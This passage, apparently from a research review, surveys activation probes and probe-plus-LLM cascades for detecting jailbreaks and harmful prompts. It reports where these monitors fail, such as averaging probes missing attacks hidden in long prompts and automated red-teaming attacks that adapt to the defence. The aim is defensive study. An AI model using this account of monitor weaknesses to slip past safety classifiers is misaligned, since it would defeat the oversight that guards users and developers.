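| 100 tokens, 50 of them harmful | 4.5 | 9.5 | 10 | 10 |
| 100,000 tokens, 50 of them harmful | −0.99 | −0.89 | 10 | 10 |
| 100,000 harmless tokens, one with a stray score of 8 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 8 | −0.1 |

As the last row shows, the drawback of using the maximum is that one stray token causes a false alarm. If one token in a million had a stray high score, about 59% of harmless prompts with 900,000 tokens would contain at least one such token.

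An exponential moving average that weights the newest token and the previous average equally smooths too little to prevent this. The stray token, which scores 8, would raise the average from −1 to 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−1) = 3.5.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected combines rolling windows with attention weights. Stray tokens can affect it more than the table suggests, because they may also receive high attention weights. A stray token with 20 times the usual weight would raise its window's average to 5.2.

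### Errors on the Gemini tests

The training data was mostly short prompts, including attacks, ordinary requests and harmless security questions, plus a few multi-turn conversations. It contained no long prompts, no jailbreaks and no examples from automated red teaming, in which one language model rewrites attacks to get past the probe. Kramár and colleagues also set the thresholds on short prompts, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack.

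The table gives error rates in per cent. The last column is for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read each prompt and judged it directly.

| Test | Shift in training data | Mean | Attention | Rolling attention | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short attacks missed | Yes | 13.7 | 10.0 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Attacks in long prompts missed | No | 99.1 | 87.9 | 3.0 | 6.1 |
| Ordinary long prompts flagged | No | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
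| Multi-turn attacks missed | Yes | 63.3 | 35.9 | 26.3 | 13.5 |
| Harmless multi-turn conversations flagged | Yes | 8.2 | 3.3 | 11.5 | 19.7 |
| Known jailbreaks missed | No | 70.5 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 8.7 |
| Automated red-teaming attacks missed | No | 47.6 | 43.4 | 42.5 | 20.6 |

The rolling probe nearly solved the long-prompt problem without training on any long prompts. Taking a plain maximum was less reliable. One MultiMax probe missed 0.4% of the long attacks but flagged 7.8% of ordinary long prompts, and a version with twice as many scoring directions flagged 82% of them.

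The rolling probe missed 2.4% of known jailbreaks and 8.6% of short attacks, although both contained the same kind of request. The jailbreak wording may itself have raised the scores, but as in Doda's study, the tests included no harmless requests in the same wording to check this.

Multi-turn attacks remained difficult even though the training data included some. There were only 41 of them among 3,175 training examples, so this is a weak test of what multi-turn data can do. The exponential moving average missed just 5.4% of the multi-turn attacks, but it flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. (All the false alarm rates on these conversations are multiples of 1/61, so there were probably only 61 of them.)

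Kramár and colleagues also searched for better probes with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs to improve them. The best design it found missed 27.6% of attacks from automated red teaming, compared with 11.3% of known jailbreaks. The researchers conclude that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

### Architecture and training data

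A better probe architecture can replace training on long prompts. When Kramár and colleagues added long prompts to an attention probe's training data, the share of long attacks it missed fell from 87.9% to 1.3%. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations of million-token prompts do not fit in the training hardware's memory. The rolling probe did nearly as well without training on long prompts.

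The effect of training data on the other results is less clear. Kramár and colleagues conclude that broad transfer requires both diverse data and a good architecture. However, their main comparison gave every probe the same multi-turn examples, so it doesn't show how much those examples helped. Adding long prompts to the training data reduced the attention probe's miss rate on red-teaming attacks from 43.4% to 35.5%, so training on one kind of shift may help with another.

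The best way to combine tokens also depends on what the probe detects. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained probes to recognise conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. Attention and mean probes did better than probes that took a maximum, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation rather than one passage.

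Results from other studies are mixed. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) found that max pooling detected factual errors in a model's answers better than mean pooling in all twelve combinations of model and dataset. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) found that attention pooling did worse than mean pooling when a probe judged replies, especially long ones.

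### Sending uncertain cases to a language model

A language model usually judges unfamiliar inputs better than a probe but costs far more to run. A cascade uses the probe on everything and the language model only where the probe is unsure. It has two thresholds:

- if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, the input passes
- if the score is at or above the upper threshold, the system flags the input
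- if the score is in between, the language model decides

With thresholds of −2 and 3, for example, an input scoring −5 would pass, one scoring 6 would set off the alarm, and one scoring 1 would go to the language model.

Kramár and colleagues found that a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash had a lower overall error than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error was lowest when about 8% of inputs went to Flash, and sending more raised it. This suggests the probe is more reliable than Flash when the probe's score is extreme. The evidence is fairly weak, though, because the error bars overlap and the researchers drew the cost curves by trying different thresholds on the test data.

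McKenzie and colleagues also found that a cascade combining a probe and a language model performed better than either alone. They sent the cases closest to the probe's median score to the language model and averaged the two scores. This helped even when the language model alone performed worse than the probe, so the two must have made different mistakes.

A cascade can't correct a probe's confident mistakes. If a probe averages over a long prompt and gives a hidden attack a very low score, the attack passes without reaching the language model. The probe therefore still has to transfer reasonably well, although its lower threshold can be set low so that more prompts go to the language model, since a false alarm at this stage only adds some computation.

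### Judging a reply in the context of the conversation

Anthropic built a cascade to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's earlier system had one classifier for the user's prompt and another for the reply. The reply classifier never received the prompt, so it could miss a reply whose harmful meaning was clear only from the prompt.

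Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced both with an exchange classifier. It reads the prompt first, then checks the reply a batch of tokens at a time as the model writes it, with the preceding conversation as context. This increased the system's compute use by 50%, so they added a first-stage classifier that needs less compute, and later replaced that first stage with a linear probe.

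Paid testers searched each system for jailbreaks that worked on eight target questions. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Relative cost | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
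| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two exchange classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade starting with a probe | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The reduction in compute is clear, but the evidence for better protection is weaker than it appears from the vulnerability rates. At the first system's rate, we would expect about four vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a gap this large between their combined rate and the first system's less than 5% of the time. The tests also differed, because Cunningham and colleagues changed the rewards and replaced four of the questions before testing the two cascades.

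No one in the paid programme found an attack on either cascade that produced answers to all eight questions in that much detail. Experts outside the programme did find such attacks on the cascade of two exchange classifiers, using automated tools and considerable effort.

In the final system, the probe scores every exchange and sends about 5.5% of traffic to an exchange classifier. The system then combines the two scores:

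final score = 0.55 · probe + 0.45 · classifier

Combining the probe with the classifier works well because their errors are less similar than those of two exchange classifiers. On a fixed set of about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges, the probe alone was almost as good as the larger exchange classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific questions.

Training this probe posed a problem, because it has to give a score at every token while each training exchange has only one label. Suppose two exchanges open with the same harmless question, and one of them later turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probability of harm during the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving token t the weight

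wₜ = exp(zₜ/τ) / Σ exp(zⱼ/τ)

where zₜ is the probe's average score over the last 16 tokens and τ is 1. A token with z = 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with z = −3 (e⁶ ≈ 403). In a harmful exchange, almost all of the loss comes from the part that already looks suspicious, so the probe can score the opening as harmless. In a harmless exchange, the same weights penalise the highest scores, which are the likeliest to cause a false alarm.

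Averaging over 16 tokens and weighting the loss each made attacks succeed less often, and using both worked best. In principle, this kind of training suits gradual attacks, whose early messages are harmless. But Cunningham and colleagues don't report separate results for multi-turn attacks, and they cut the exchanges in the fixed set to 20,000 tokens, which is much shorter than the longest Gemini prompts.

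### Asking the model to classify the input

David and Fomin improved a probe by adding a request to classify the user's message. They discarded the added text after reading the activation, so it did not affect the reply to the user. To find out which part of the request mattered, they compared several versions on datasets left out of training.

The table shows how each version changed the average AUC, in points.

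| Added text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact about the ocean | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| A request to read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify the message by its length | −1.6 | +1.2 | +3.1 |
| Classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

The labels A and B have no meaning of their own, so the better ranking can't depend on naming the danger. David and Fomin conclude that the improvement comes from asking the model to classify at all. This fits the Llama and Gemma results fairly well, but asking Llama to classify by length made its probe worse, so asking for a classification isn't always enough.

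Naming the classes matters more when the threshold is strict. The request for "malicious" or "benign" and the request for A or B gave similar AUCs, but at a false positive rate of 1%, the first raised the share of attacks caught on Llama by 19.6 percentage points on average, while the second lowered it by 8.4. On HarmBench, for example, the probe caught 24.2% of harmful requests with no added text, 44.8% with the named classes and 4.5% with A and B.

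To see what the added text did to the activations, David and Fomin calculated a difference-of-means direction from all but one source of attacks and tested it on the remaining source. On Gemma, the AUC rose from 0.74 without added text to about 0.93 with it. The average cosine similarity between the directions for different sources rose from 0.18 (nearly perpendicular) without added text to 0.90 with a request to classify.

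However, the AUC reached about 0.93 with any added text, so the improvement can't be due to the request to classify. A simpler explanation is that when every message ends with the same text, the probe always reads the same final token, which removes much of the variation caused by how users end their messages. This would also fit the earlier finding that typing errors near the end of a message disrupt last-token probes. Llama and Qwen started at 0.93 and 0.96 and hardly changed.

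Gemma's original problem was also less severe for a trained probe than it looks from the 0.74. Logistic regression on the same model already averaged an AUC of about 0.92 on unseen datasets with no added text, so the practical gain was only about three points.

Added text also helped probes that combine many tokens, but the request to classify mattered less for them. With four such probes on Llama's last layer, the unrelated fact raised the AUC by 1.5 points on average, and the request to answer "malicious" or "benign" raised it by about 1.9. All these tests used single messages, so nobody knows yet whether the method helps late in a conversation.

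### Probes that read several layers

A probe on one layer depends on the developer choosing the right layer, and the layer that works best on the training data may not work best on new data. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, tested an alternative on nine models and seven safety benchmarks. They calculated a score at each layer and trained a small classifier on the scores. Their own method, Geometry-Lite, first summarises the scores in 39 numbers, such as the share of layers in which the prompt falls on the unsafe side.

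The table gives average AUCs for benchmarks that were in the training data and for benchmarks left out of it.

| Probe | Familiar benchmarks | Unseen benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 0.941 | 0.842 |
| All layers, difference of means | 0.911 | 0.889 |
| All layers, logistic regression | 0.954 | 0.889 |
| Geometry-Lite | 0.955 | 0.898 |

Using all layers helped much more on unseen benchmarks than on familiar ones, but the gain was uneven. Geometry-Lite raised the AUC from 0.835 to 0.990 on WildJailbreak, but only from 0.754 to 0.763 on BeaverTails.

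The comparison also shows that a boundary that performs better on familiar data can perform worse on new data. Sim and Park measured how far apart each method placed safe and unsafe prompts, relative to the spread within each group. On the three hardest unseen benchmarks, logistic regression kept only 31% of the separation it had achieved on its training data. A score based on distances to the two class averages started with much less separation but kept 95% of it. Logistic regression may be relying on small differences specific to the training benchmarks, whereas averages are harder to tailor to them.

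The simpler score also ranked prompts slightly better on those three benchmarks, with an AUC of 0.837 compared with 0.821 for the full Geometry-Lite. But it caught only 37.5% of unsafe prompts at a 5% false positive rate, so even with more layers, most unsafe prompts in the hardest data went undetected.

Probes in other studies also did better when they read more layers. The probe in the Anthropic system reads every layer, and Cunningham and colleagues found that attacks succeeded more often when it read fewer. On Llama-3.1-8B, *ForeSight* (2026) combined signals from several layers to predict harmfulness and had an average F1 score of 73.1%, compared with 59.9% for the best single-layer probe. *ForeSight* also selects which features to use, which may account for part of the difference.

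### When one kind of training data covers another

Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, found that the value of training a probe on many kinds of conversation, which is the usual advice, depends on what the probe has to detect. The experiments covered three tasks on Gemma-3-27B: recognising high-stakes situations, recognising replies that could harm someone, and checking whether a reply followed the user's instructions. Each task had four to six kinds of conversation, such as medical dialogues or traces of an assistant using tools.

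Checkervarty trained probes on one kind and tested them on the others, then trained probes on every kind except the one being tested. The last column compares the AUC improvement from this incomplete training set with that from the full set. All figures here are for real conversations.

| Task | Kinds of conversation | AUC on other kinds after training on one | Share of improvement without the tested kind |
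|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situations | 4 | 0.87 | 95% |
| Harmful replies | 4 | 0.75 | 76% |
| Following instructions | 6 | 0.59 | 51% |

A probe for high-stakes situations can be trained on one kind of conversation and work nearly as well on the others, but a probe for instruction following needs training examples of every kind. The two tasks hardly differed in difficulty when the training and test conversations were of the same kind, since 9 to 17 real examples were typically enough for half of the eventual improvement.

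This gives developers a way to estimate how much data they need before they know what real traffic will look like. If there are K kinds and T is the AUC on other kinds, a mixed training set has to be larger than a set of the right kind by a factor of roughly

R = 1 + 2(K − 1)(1 − T)

R is 1 when T is 1, because any kind of example works, and K when T is 0.5, because only examples of the right kind help. For the instructions task, the formula gives 1 + 2 × 5 × 0.41 = 5.1, and the measured value was 4.7. The formula is usually less accurate. On synthetic data, it came within a factor of two of the measured value for only 8 of 13 kinds.

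In some of the instruction tests, the model had to respond to a new document or question but repeated its earlier answer. Probes needed the most training data to detect this failure. On the two test sets of this kind, the average AUC rose from 0.63 with 80 synthetic training examples to 0.81 with 590. Probes seem to learn little from single exchanges about failures that depend on how one turn relates to the next.

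Checkervarty did not test whether training on short harmful exchanges also works for long ones, because the conversations had at most 1,024 tokens and most of the harmful replies answered a single message. The decision about when to stop training also used other conversations from the same sources as the test sets, so the test sets were not completely independent of training.

When a probe's training data doesn't cover a new setting, even a few examples from that setting can help. McKenzie and colleagues started with probes trained on synthetic conversations and added labelled examples from the datasets they would later test on. As few as 32 examples improved the results, and with more, the probes outperformed a 70-billion-parameter language model that judged the same conversations. Probes trained on both sources also did better than probes trained only on the new examples, even with 256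 new examples.
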